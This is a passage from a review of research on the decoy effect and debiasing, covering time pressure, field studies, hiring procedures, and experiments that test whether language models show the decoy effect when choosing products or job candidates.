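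When Vonasch and colleagues repeated three of Hsee's experiments in 2023, all three preferences for the lesser option reappeared in separate evaluation, but joint evaluation corrected them less reliably than in the original experiments. For instance, people who saw both dinnerware sets did not significantly prefer the larger one. Comparing options lets people notice that one is better, but they may still miss this or care about something else, such as not wanting a box with broken plates.

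Joint evaluation can also change what people care about. In 1994, Bazerman and colleagues gave people hypothetical job offers. Those who considered one offer paid more attention to how the salary compared with colleagues' pay, while those who compared several offers paid more attention to their own salary. Both concerns can be reasonable, but someone who takes the job will work beside those colleagues every day and may seldom think about the offers they turned down. A side-by-side comparison can therefore lead people to give too much weight to differences that will matter little afterwards.

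Comparing candidates side by side helps a hiring panel judge them on performance instead of stereotypes, but a third candidate can act as a decoy. The gender experiment had no third candidate, so it could not measure this effect. With two finalists, the panel gets the benefit of comparison without the risk of a decoy. With more than two, it can remove dominated candidates and then compare the rest. This will not remove extreme candidates like those in *Social Decoys*, who changed ratings without being dominated.

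Separate evaluation isolates an option only if the evaluator has not seen the others. Someone who scores three candidates in a row will see the decoy, possibly first. A decoy seen this way can still have an effect, as it did in Park and Kim's experiments. Giving each candidate to a different evaluator prevents this, but some evaluators are stricter than others. If one evaluator scores everybody a point lower than another does, the stricter evaluator's candidate will lose to an equally good one.

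### Choosing in a hurry

People who recommend slowing down may mean lifting a deadline, making choosers think, or making them wait. Lifting a deadline lets choosers finish comparing the options. Requiring them to think, for example by writing out reasons, makes them work harder but may lead them to a weak reason, as it did for the student in Simonson's supermarket example. Making them wait with nothing to do adds no information or reasoning, although a first impression may fade.

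Most experiments on decoys have studied deadlines. Pettibone gave students 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to look at a table of three products. The values then disappeared, and the students had to choose as fast as they could, which took about a second. The analysis of decoys covered 79 students, or about 20 for each viewing time.

Across all viewing times, the students chose the target 56% of the time and the competitor 31%. The gap grew by about 5 percentage points for each extra second, which implies a gap of roughly 10 points at two seconds and 40 at eight. However, the effect was weaker at six seconds than at four, and Pettibone could not explain why.

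Hurrying people is nevertheless a poor remedy. With two seconds to choose, students showed a smaller decoy effect than with eight, but they chose the decoy itself 19% of the time, compared with 6%.

Some of the change may come from guessing. If people choose the decoy only when they guess, and guesses fall equally on all three options, then 57% of choices at two seconds were guesses (three times 19%), compared with 18% at eight. That much guessing would make the gap between target and competitor at two seconds about half the gap at eight, but in the fitted trend it is only a quarter. Pettibone made a similar correction by subtracting each student's decoy choices from their other choices, and the target's advantage still grew with time. But the correction left only 58 students, because it produced zero or negative values for the rest.

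Eight seconds was roughly how long students in a preliminary study had taken when they could choose at their own pace. The experiment therefore shows that the decoy effect takes a few seconds to develop, but it does not show what happens when people take longer than they normally would.

Noguchi and Stewart reproduce the result with a computer model, *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, in which simulated people repeatedly compare two options on one attribute. When the model allows fewer comparisons, choices become more random and the decoy effect gets smaller. The compromise effect also shrinks, as it did among Pettibone's students, for whom it became significant only at six seconds.

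In 2014, Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote varied decision time in an experiment on the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles and so helps the dissimilar one. Their result went in the same direction. Gaudeul and Crosetto report that the effect grew as the time limit rose from one second to two and then five, but they cite it as a finding about decoys. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* likewise describes research in which time pressure reduced the similarity effect. These results are useful evidence for models that build up a preference through comparisons, but they are not direct evidence about decoys.

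Time pressure can affect other biases differently. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026) found that time pressure made framing effects larger. Hurried people avoided risk more strongly when they read about possible gains and took more risk when they read about possible losses. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at less information and concentrated on whatever matched the problem's wording. People see a frame in the first words they read, whereas a decoy has no influence until they have compared it with another option. More time may therefore reduce framing effects while allowing the decoy effect to develop.

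### Having time to revise

Gaudeul and Crosetto followed people for longer and let them change their minds. Their participants in Grenoble had to buy a fixed amount of petrol and kept any money they did not spend. Each offer showed a quantity and a price but no price per litre. The decoy offered the same quantity as the target at a higher price, so it was obviously worse than the target, but comparing the target with the competitor took some arithmetic.

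People had 20 seconds on each screen and could click on a different offer whenever they liked. A computer then picked one of the 20 seconds at random, and the offer selected at that moment counted for payment. If someone had not clicked by then, they got a random offer. This gave people a reason to choose quickly and then switch if they found a better offer, and it let the researchers see which offer each person preferred at every moment.

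In the first experiment, with 111 participants, the target's lead over the competitor rose to about 25 percentage points in the first few seconds and fell almost to zero by the end. In the second, with 198 participants, almost none of them students, the lead fell to about a third of its peak. The lead fell because many people who had clicked on the target early switched to the competitor, and because people who took longer over their first click were less biased to begin with.

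This pattern is compatible with Pettibone's result, since his longest viewing time ended at about the point where the effect starts to decline here. Extra time can help, but the conditions here were favourable. The offers usually had different prices per litre, so anyone who did the arithmetic could find the better one and earn more by switching. In the first experiment, the effect did not fall when the two good offers had the same price per litre. Someone choosing between two equally attractive beers is in that position, because no calculation would reveal a mistake.

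The payment rule may also have exaggerated the early peak. People could avoid getting the decoy at random by quickly clicking any other option, and the target was the easiest to recognise as better than the decoy. Gaudeul and Crosetto acknowledge this but consider it a minor concern, partly because many participants did not follow the fast-then-slow strategy. They are more cautious about whether the decline would occur in ordinary shopping, where people can stop thinking and move on as soon as they have chosen.

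Evidence is mixed on whether more thought reduces the decoy effect. Gaudeul and Crosetto describe studies that found larger decoy effects among people who rely on intuition and among those tired by an earlier task. But they also describe a 2021 study by Cataldo and Cohen in which people's faster decisions showed a smaller decoy effect than their slower ones. Comparisons of fast and slow decisions are hard to interpret because people may take longer when the options are close in value, which is also when decoys have the most influence.

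The table summarises the experiments that controlled or tracked decision time.

| Experiment | What changed | Bias | Effect of more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettibone | Viewing time, 2 to 8 seconds | Decoy effect | Larger |
| Pettibone | Viewing time, 2 to 8 seconds | Compromise effect | Larger |
| Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote | Decision time | Similarity effect | Larger |
| Gaudeul and Crosetto | Up to 20 seconds, with revisions | Decoy effect | Larger at first, then smaller |
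| *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects* | Time pressure or none | Framing effect | Smaller |

### Waiting and distraction

None of these experiments made people wait after seeing the options. Gaudeul and Crosetto mention studies in which imposed waits led to more patient choices about money and healthier food choices. Those choices involve temptation, and a wait gives the urge time to pass. A decoy creates no urge, so a wait may not reduce the decoy effect.

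A preference formed with a decoy may also last. Pettibone describes a 2008 study by Yoon and Simonson in which preferences from menus with a dominated decoy were more stable a week later than those from menus designed to produce a compromise effect. If people settle on the target before the wait begins, they may just confirm it the next day. A wait seems more likely to help someone who has not yet made even a provisional choice.

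In 2006, Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the bolder claim that people make better complex decisions if they think about something else first. Participants read about cars described by either four or twelve attributes, where the best car had the most good attributes. They then either thought about the cars for four minutes or solved anagrams. With twelve attributes, those who had solved anagrams chose the best car more often. The researchers proposed that people keep weighing the information unconsciously while distracted, and can handle more of it that way.

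In *On Making the Right Choice*, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested the claim that distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation. They found no advantage for distraction in an experiment with 399 participants, run under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable. They also combined the earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found the advantage only in studies with small samples. If distraction really helped, large studies should have detected it more reliably than small ones. They concluded that the claim has no reliable support.

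This removes one reason to expect a delay to reduce the decoy effect, but it does not show that a delay has no effect. The car experiments measured how often people found the best of several options, whereas a decoy experiment usually has two equally good ones. The decoy menu is also much simpler, with six numbers instead of dozens.

A direct test would randomly assign people to choose immediately or after a delay, and would vary which option the decoy favoured. It should also vary whether people can see the options again after the delay or must choose from memory.

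### Waiting for advice from an AI system

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied the use of delay to reduce over-reliance on AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They measured over-reliance by how often people followed wrong advice from an AI system. Their 199 participants looked at meals and chose a substitute for an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or click a button to request it. Together, these three designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with immediate display, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who might have needed the designs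 less.

During the 30 seconds, people could examine the meal and form an opinion before the advice arrived. A decoy is normally on the menu from the start, so a pause after the menu appears doesn't let people form an opinion before seeing it. The closest equivalent would be to show the shopper the two good beers, ask for a choice, and only then reveal the third. The shopper could still change their answer, but would know which beer they had preferred without the decoy.

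Later work by the same group suggests that the best timing depends on the situation. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with AI help and found that time pressure changed which kinds of help were most useful. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the help differently from others. Making everyone wait could therefore slow careful users down without improving their answers.

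Buçinca and colleagues (2025) changed the explanation instead of delaying it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions*, the AI system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained why its own suggestion differed. In an experiment with 628 people, those who received these explanations were later better at making decisions on their own than those who received explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and their AI-assisted decisions were no less accurate. For a shopper influenced by a decoy, such an explanation might point out that the cheap beer is better than the third beer, but that this doesn't show whether it is better than the expensive one.

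## Field studies and reviews of debiasing at work

Most experiments described so far asked people to make imaginary choices from small tables of numbers. People at work often choose equipment they have handled or applicants they have met, and a decoy may affect them less. Field evidence on whether it does is mixed, and researchers have barely tested remedies for the decoy effect in workplaces. They know more about structured hiring and training against other biases, but few studies of either followed practising professionals making real decisions.

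### Decoys outside tables of numbers

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, reported 38 studies, many with options that people could see, taste or touch. In 19 of these studies, people chose among products such as fruit, hotel rooms, jelly beans and popcorn, with or without a decoy, and none of the 19 showed a significant decoy effect. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted half-strength grape Kool-Aid. Adding the half-strength drink lowered the share of people who chose the full-strength grape from 53% to 39%.

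Across the 19 studies, the target's share fell by an average of 6 percentage points when the decoy was present, and the decoy took 6% of choices. The decoys therefore took most of their choices from the product they resembled, and the competitor's share hardly changed. This pattern was an assumption in marketing models before Huber and colleagues' original experiment.

The researchers also kept the options the same and changed only how they presented them. In two experiments with gambles, the competitor offered a 73% chance of a small prize and the target a 28% chance of a larger one. Some people saw the chance of winning as a number and others as the shaded part of a wheel.

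| Experiment | Chance of winning shown as | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Number | 14% | 28% |
| First | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Second | Number | 21% | 37% |
| Second | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy effect was 11 points larger with numbers than with the wheel in the first experiment and 15 points larger in the second. Each difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so only the second is significant on its own. The wheel made the risky gamble more popular when there was no decoy. With the decoy present, the two formats gave nearly the same result, so an experiment with only three-option menus would not have shown the difference.

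The result was similar for television sets. When picture quality was shown as a rating, the decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%, but when people saw a photograph of the picture, the target's share fell from 53% to 35%. A repeat with 4,033 web users is harder to interpret because many of them chose the decoy. When they saw ratings, the target's share was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it. A decoy effect appeared only after the researchers subtracted an estimate of how many people had answered at random.

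*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts by Yang and Lynn to produce the decoy effect, covering 23 kinds of product. Only 11 succeeded, fewer than the studies' statistical power would predict. The table shows how many tests in each project found a significant effect.

| How people saw the attributes | Frederick and colleagues | Yang and Lynn |
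|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 4 of 5 | 9 of 37 |
| Numbers plus pictures or words | 2 of 5 | – |
| At least one attribute without numbers | 0 of 27 | 2 of 54 |

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that a decoy can work only if people find it hard to choose between the two good options and notice that one of them dominates the decoy. Some of the failures fit this reply. In the hotel study, 13% of people chose the decoy, so they may not have seen it as worse. Most people already know whether they prefer apples to oranges, so that choice may not have been hard. The gambles shown as wheels are harder to explain this way. Only one person in the two wheel groups chose the decoy, so people evidently saw that it was worse, yet it had no effect.

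*Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* cites later research that mostly supports the idea that decoys work better with numbers than with other formats. This is a problem for structured hiring and purchasing, because a panel that scores every candidate from 1 to 10 on each criterion produces the kind of table in which decoys work best. If members then choose by looking over the table instead of adding up the scores, they could be more susceptible to a decoy than if they had just discussed the candidates.

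### Decoys in real markets

*Profiting from the Decoy Effect* analysed sales at an online retailer that describes diamonds with numbers and grades. Shoppers there can find pairs in which one diamond is better than the other and costs the same or less. According to the paper's statistical model, shoppers noticed such a pair 11% to 25% of the time, and when they did, the better diamond sold at 1.8 to 3.2 times its usual rate. The decoy effect increased the retailer's gross profit by an estimated 14.3%.

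Like the British wine study mentioned at the start, this analysis used existing sales instead of assigning decoys at random. A diamond that dominates another is by definition better value than the other, and good-value diamonds sell quickly even without a decoy effect. The estimate therefore depends on how well the model separates the decoy's influence from the appeal of good value.

In *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024) describe a randomized experiment on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. If an artist offered a basic plan for 300 yen and a better one for 500 yen, a third plan at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan would be a decoy.

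The researchers selected 8,578 artists who had two plans and no decoy. They emailed 7,584 of them, chosen at random, to suggest adding a decoy plan, and did not email the other 994. Only 4.4% of the emailed artists added one, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The main analysis excluded artists with no sales before or after the emails, which left 3,952.

Few artists followed the suggestion, so the researchers estimated the decoy's effect by dividing the difference in sales between the two groups by the difference in how many artists added a decoy. This gave an increase of 5.43 in the natural logarithm of monthly sales (p = 0.054). When they split the artists by earlier sales, the increase was significant only for the middle half, at 5.75.

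Kato and colleagues report this last figure as a sales increase of about 5.7%. But an increase of 5.75 in the logarithm of sales means multiplying sales by e^5.75, or about 314, which is not a plausible effect of adding a third subscription plan.

The two groups differed by 3.5 percentage points in how many artists added a decoy, so average log sales must have differed by roughly 5.43 × 0.035 = 0.19. Sales were therefore about 21% higher in the emailed group, although hardly any of its members had added a decoy. The emails may have prompted artists to promote their work in other ways, or the groups may have differed by chance. The estimate of 5.43 is probably too high, because it assumes that the emails affected sales only through the decoy plans and so attributes the whole difference to them.

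The pattern of sales does not look much like a decoy effect either. A decoy should move subscribers from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan and so raise the average payment. In the full sample, the number of subscribers rose but the average payment did not. Fans who want to support an artist may also be happy to pay 1,000 yen for the same rewards, so the third plan might not be inferior to them.

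The researchers also compared 10,000 new subscriptions without random assignment. Among users who had paid no artists that month, the odds of choosing the target over the competitor were 1.71 times as high when a decoy was on offer. In the fitted model, this ratio falls to 1.17 for users who had paid one artist and 0.80 for those who had paid two. More experienced buyers may be less susceptible to decoys, but the artists who chose to add one may also have changed their plans in other ways.

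The journal has retracted a more direct field study, *The Decoy Effect as a Nudge* (Li, Sun and Chen, 2019), so it can no longer be used as evidence. The paper reported three experiments in food factories that offered workers an inferior way to clean their hands, to encourage them to use the usual one. The Association for Psychological Science took down its news story, *Giving Employees ‘Decoy’ Sanitizer Options Could Improve Hand Hygiene* (2018), because of the retraction.

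### Nurses choosing equipment

Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli (2018), in *Behavioral Public HR*, tested several biases among 602 nursing staff of a health authority in northern Italy. In the decoy experiment, the staff imagined buying one of two diagnostic instruments. One cost €7,500 and produced electronic records, and the other cost €9,000 and produced electronic and paper records. Half the staff also saw a decoy that cost €9,000 and produced only paper records. The share choosing the €9,000 instrument with both kinds of record rose from 61% without the decoy to 84% with it.

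The 23-point increase is large, and it is an exception to the pattern that Frederick and colleagues found, because the type of record was not a number. The menu copies the well-known *Economist* subscription example, which Frederick and colleagues had failed to replicate. The nurses may have responded to information as well as to dominance, because a price of €9,000 for the paper-only version suggests that paper records are valuable, which makes the combined version look like a bargain.

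Cantarelli and colleagues tried remedies for four biases, but none for the decoy effect. Three of the remedies were short messages that explained the bias and related it to the decision the staff were about to make.

| Bias | Size without a remedy | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect | 23 points | None | – |
| Following official guidance towards a worse instrument | 15 points | Explanation | No gap remained |
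| Framing software reviews as 80% satisfied or 20% dissatisfied | 8 points | Showing both figures | Ratings matched the positive frame |
| Anchoring on last year's performance score | 14 points | Explanation | No improvement |
| Halo effect, in which technical skill affects ratings of social skill | 3 points | Explanation | No improvement |

The success with official guidance is less certain than the table suggests. Without the explanation, 15% of staff chose the worse instrument when they read no guidance, and 30% did when the regional government recommended it. With the explanation, the figure was 11% in both cases. The explanation therefore reduced the effect of the guidance by 15 points, but this estimate has a standard error of about 9 because each group had only around 60 people. Following official guidance may also not be a bias, since the regional government might know something about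 the instruments that the nurses do not.

The different results may depend on whether people can act on the warning. If a nurse is warned that official guidance can mislead, she can ignore the guidance and compare the instruments. A warning that last year's score should not matter is harder to act on, because she has already seen the score and cannot tell how far it has shifted her opinion. A warning about decoys, which this experiment did not test, might work better than the one about anchoring, because she could cross out the dominated instrument and compare the other two again.

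### Structured interviews and prediction

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a defined scale. Researchers usually judge interviews by validity, the correlation between interview scores and later job performance.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang, Berry and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. Employers can measure the performance only of people they hired, which narrows the range of scores and usually weakens the correlation between scores and performance. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier analysts had often adjusted too much for this. Their new estimates of the correlation were 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, compared with 0.51 and 0.38 in an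 influential 1998 review. Structured interviews ranked first among the methods examined, ahead of cognitive ability tests at 0.31.

If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.42 means that an applicant who scores above the median in a structured interview has a 64% chance of performing above the median in the job, compared with 56% for an unstructured interview. Structure helps, but predictions from even the best method are often wrong.

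A hiring method can become better at predicting performance without becoming less biased. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job and would do it equally well, and that interview scores have a correlation of 0.42 with performance within each group. If interviewers then raise every man's score by 0.3 standard deviations and the employer hires the top 10%, men get 63% of the jobs. The correlation across all applicants falls only to about 0.415, so a validity study would barely detect the bias.

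Asking everyone the same questions can make scores more accurate by removing the luck of which questions came up, even if the interviewer's prejudices stay the same. A decoy's effect is even harder to detect from validity, because it matters mainly when two applicants are close. Validity studies also do not compare panels that saw a third applicant with panels that did not.

### Scoring each attribute before the overall judgment

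In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) extended the logic of the structured interview to business decisions, such as whether to buy a company. In their procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, decision-makers first agree on a short list of attributes that matter. They then assess each attribute separately, using only evidence about that attribute. They discuss the overall decision only after completing all the assessments, and they can use their intuition at that stage.

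The procedure is meant to stop an early impression from influencing everything that follows. If a board decides in the first five minutes that it likes a company, it may read later evidence about management or debt too favourably. Assessing each attribute separately makes it easier to see that the company is strong on one and weak on another.

Kahneman had tried a similar method in the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. He recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the six scores together predicted performance much better than the previous interviews had, and that the final intuitive rating predicted it just as well as the six scores. This supports delaying intuition instead of banning it. Again, though, the comparison is about predicting performance, and each interviewer judged one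 recruit at a time with no decoy.

When there are several options, a decoy could affect the protocol at two points. The first is scoring. If assessors compare the options with one another, a decoy may widen the range they use to judge them, unless they score against a fixed reference group, such as companies the board has considered in the past. The second is the final discussion, when the board sees all the options and their scores together, so it should remove dominated options beforehand.

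### Rubrics in faculty hiring

Many American universities require hiring committees to score candidates with a rubric. For *Do Rubrics Live up to Their Promise?* (2023), Culpepper, White-Lewis and colleagues attended 64 meetings and job talks to observe how five committees at four universities used rubrics. The rubrics often helped committees clarify their criteria and agree on what counted as evidence for them. But some committees designed or used their rubrics in ways that seemed to preserve bias and might have led them to hire fewer candidates from under-represented groups.

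All five committees had chosen to use a rubric, so the study cannot show whether using one helped them. It is useful because it shows that two committees can use the same tool very differently.

Culpepper and colleagues also describe a study by Blair-Loy and colleagues (2022), which found that one engineering department hired more women after it introduced a rubric. Women still received lower scores for research productivity and impact, but higher scores for contributions to diversity made up for this. The rubric therefore changed which qualities counted but did not remove the bias from the research scores. Culpepper and colleagues caution that studies with positive results have combined rubrics with other changes to hiring.

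In the other study, Rivera and Tilcsik (2019) found that ratings of male and female university teachers differed less on a six-point scale than on a ten-point one, apparently because a perfect ten brings to mind stereotypes of brilliance. Defining the criteria is therefore not enough, because the top score on the scale can also affect the result.

A committee can also apply a criterion accurately and still disadvantage some candidates. If scholars from minority groups receive fewer grants, a criterion such as "experience with grants" will put them at a disadvantage in hiring. The decoy effect is a separate problem, and none of these studies tested whether a rubric reduces it.

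### Reviews of debiasing at work

Three reviews show how little of the wider research took place in realistic conditions.

Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025), in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, examined 38 studies of bias related to characteristics such as race, gender and age. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, covered 100 studies of more than 40 errors and biases. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for benefits that lasted at least two weeks or carried over to a different real task.

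| Review | Studies included | Realism and follow-up | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merla and colleagues | 38 | 15 used practising professionals or relevant trainees; 4 were highly realistic overall; 6 had any follow-up | Outside its scope |
| Fasolo and colleagues | 100 | 29 took place in the field | Cites the student experiment on regret |
| Korteling and colleagues | 12 | All had a follow-up; 1 tested transfer to a realistic task | None |

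Merla and colleagues found that changing the decision procedure worked more often than trying to change the decision-maker. Procedural remedies had strong effects in 14 of 18 studies, compared with 7 of 18 for remedies such as training and warnings. A strong effect here means a clear reduction across the whole sample, whatever its size. Only two of the 38 studies found a strong effect in an applied professional setting. In one, a standard protocol for managing labour reduced caesarean rates and improved newborn health among Black patients. In the other, about 12 hours of police training improved officers' conduct and reduced complaints of discrimination over roughly ten months.

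The remedies most relevant to criteria and rubrics had the best record, succeeding in seven of eight studies. In one, a detailed rubric removed a racial gap in the grading of schoolwork. Another was Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment, but a larger study later failed to reproduce the original bias. Three others lengthened a shortlist from three candidates to six, which put more women on the shortlist but did not change who got the job. At least two of these three must be among the seven successes, so the count partly reflects which outcome the researchers chose to measure.

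Some successful remedies could just as easily create a bias. In several hiring experiments, researchers displayed candidates from one social group together and listed the others individually, which drew attention to the latter. Grouping the majority candidates led people to select more minority candidates, and grouping the minority candidates led them to select fewer. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, list decoys among the possible remedies. They cite an experiment in which decoys reduced gender discrimination, and suggest that a lender could include weaker applicants from a dominant group to make the strengths of minority applicants easier to see.

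A decoy used in this way may offset a prejudice if the organiser knows the prejudice's direction and size, but it adds a second error if the organiser is wrong about either. It also relies on evaluators being swayed by an applicant who should not affect their choice between the others, so an organisation cannot easily use decoys for fairness while training its staff to resist them.

### Training people or changing the procedure

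Fasolo and colleagues similarly divide remedies into "debiasing" and "choice architecture". They define debiasing more narrowly than is usual in this research, as training, warnings and feedback that help people notice and correct their own errors. Choice architecture covers changes to the options or to how people see them. Only 5 of the 32 debiasing studies took place in the field, compared with 22 of the 62 choice architecture studies. The other six studies combined the two approaches. No study compared them directly, and only two looked at group decisions, although groups make many of the most important decisions at work.

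They classify the regret warning tested by Connolly and colleagues as choice architecture and describe it as a workplace example, although the participants were students.

Fasolo and colleagues suggest that training suits the early stages of a decision, when nobody knows the best option, and that choice architecture suits the later stages, once someone has identified it. Removing decoys does not fit this division well, because it is a form of choice architecture but can be done early, before anyone has a favourite.

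Their review also left out studies where the best option depended on personal preferences, because such studies offer no objective measure of improvement. Standard decoy experiments are of this kind, since choosing between the two good beers is a matter of taste. This exclusion partly explains why the review includes few decoy studies.

People may also forget their training. Korteling and colleagues screened 52 reports and found only 12 that met their standards, describing 17 experiments. Eleven of the 12 reports tested educational games or videos, mostly aimed at six biases relevant to intelligence analysis. Benefits often lasted 8 to 12 weeks, and games usually worked at least as well as videos. The researchers concluded that there was still too little evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

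The one study that tested transfer gave 290 students a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Up to 52 days earlier, some had played a training game about several biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They did not know that the game and the case were connected. Trained students were 19% less likely than untrained ones to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

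Korteling and colleagues take the 19% lower chance of making a mistake to mean that only about 19% of the students had transferred what they learned, and they call the evidence marginal. That is a misreading, because the figure can't be used to work out how many students applied the training. Their other criticism is stronger. They suspect that the students had learned a specific trick, looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and had not become better at reasoning in general.

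To counter decoys, buyers might only need to remember to remove the dominated option, because every standard decoy menu has the same structure. An organisation can also build this step into its purchasing form so that nobody has to remember it. Merla and colleagues similarly argue that procedures in general depend less on what people remember than on whether staff follow them. A trial in a purchasing department could therefore record how often buyers completed the step as well as what they bought.

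## Experiments on whether AI systems are moved by decoys

People increasingly let language models shop for them and screen job applicants, and a decoy on a product page or a shortlist could influence those choices too. Direct tests have found the decoy effect in several models, but most of those models are old by late-2026 standards. The newer and larger experiments mainly test other influences, such as ratings, sales messages and preselected options.

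### Turning the beer menu into a prompt

To adapt the human experiment, a researcher can put the beer menu in a prompt and ask the model to pick a beer. Some prompts list only the two good beers, and others add the decoy. Each prompt starts a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers. Models usually choose their words partly at random, with the amount of randomness set by a number called the temperature, so the researcher sends the same prompt many times and counts the answers. When developers reveal the probability of each possible answer, as some do, the researcher doesn't need to repeat the prompt.

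Models often favour an option because of its place in the list or the letter beside it, so researchers rotate the order. This stops position from helping one beer on average, but the average can still mislead. If a model always picks the last option, rotating the order gives the target 50% of choices from two beers and 33% from three. The 17-point fall looks like a reversed decoy effect, although the model has not compared the beers. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, warn of a similar problem with two products, where a model that always picks the first one produces an even split that looks like indifference. Researchers therefore need to check the results for each order as well as the average.

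The menu without a decoy shows how often the model chooses each beer to begin with. A model may choose the same beer every time, which a group of people rarely does. If that beer is the target, a decoy cannot raise its share. One solution is to adjust the prices until the model's choices are split almost evenly between the beers.

Researchers can also measure influence in money. Buecheler and colleagues added sales messages to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the messages each led the model to choose the promoted product at least 95% of the time, yet their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. The same method could put a price on a decoy's effect, provided the target still dominates the decoy at the higher price.

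### One model asked 600 times

Six hundred answers from one model are like 600 answers from one person who forgets each question before hearing the next. This is an advantage over experiments on people. Many of the students Huber and colleagues retested after two weeks may have repeated their earlier answers, but a model has no record of its earlier choices when it starts a new conversation.

The large number of answers can also give a false sense of precision. With 600 answers in each condition, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, but only for one version of one model answering one set of prompts. It does not show how the model would choose among other beers, or how its successor would choose among the same ones. For those questions, testing ten more products would be more informative than running a thousand more repetitions. At a temperature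 of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so only new prompts add evidence.

A model's percentages also don't measure how many people a decoy would sway. If 60% of shoppers choose the cheap beer, the other 40% probably have different tastes, but a model may choose it 60% of the time because its word choice is partly random or because its answer changes with the order of the options. Researchers who want to compare models with people need a human group. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) recruited crowdworkers to judge the credibility of medical information alongside simulated judges.

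### Early tests of tuned and untuned models

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, asked whether the decoy effect comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train a model further on examples of instructions and good responses. Many also use human feedback, rewarding answers that people prefer. The researchers had models from before and after such training choose among frying pans, phones, cars and properties described by price and quality. They used four wordings and every order of the options.

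The table shows how many percentage points the target's share rose when the decoy was present. Averaging the two columns cancels out any general preference for cheap or expensive products, and gives roughly the target's share of all choices minus 50%.

| Model | Expensive target | Cheap target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci, untuned | −15 | −17 | −16 |
| DaVinci-002, tuned | −13 | −8 | −10.5 |
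| DaVinci-003, tuned with human feedback | −2 | 8 | 3 |
| T5, untuned | 2 | −15 | −6.5 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | −18 | 20 | 1 |
| Mistral, untuned | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| Mistral-Instruct, tuned | 24 | −3 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4, tuned with human feedback | 38 | 5 | 21.5 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces biases or strengthens existing ones. The average score rose with tuning in all three model families they could compare, but the untuned DaVinci is a poor baseline. It picked the last option almost every time, which by itself produces a score of about −17. Much of DaVinci's increase after tuning could therefore have come from the model starting to respond to the products at all.

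Even without a decoy, Flan-T5 chose the expensive product almost every time, so a decoy could hardly make that product more popular. Adding an even more expensive decoy instead drew some choices away from the product.

The average decoy effect was close to zero in DaVinci-003 and Flan-T5. There is better evidence of the effect in Mistral-Instruct and GPT-4, but it appeared almost only when the expensive product was the target. GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so the researchers first showed it an unrelated example, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. OpenAI had not released an untuned GPT-4, so the researchers could not measure how much tuning contributed to its result.

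### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs, including welder, nurse and software developer. For the nursing job, the target had 3 years' experience of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, the competitor had 6 and 3, and the decoy had 2 and 5. The prompt said that both qualifications were equally important, so the target and competitor were tied at nine years each.

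The researchers presented the candidates in all six orders. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and collected 100 answers from GPT-4 for each order. The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for every job except mechanical engineer with GPT-4. The average increase was larger for GPT-4. With 600 answers in each condition, an increase of about 7 percentage points from an even split is significant at the 1% level they used.

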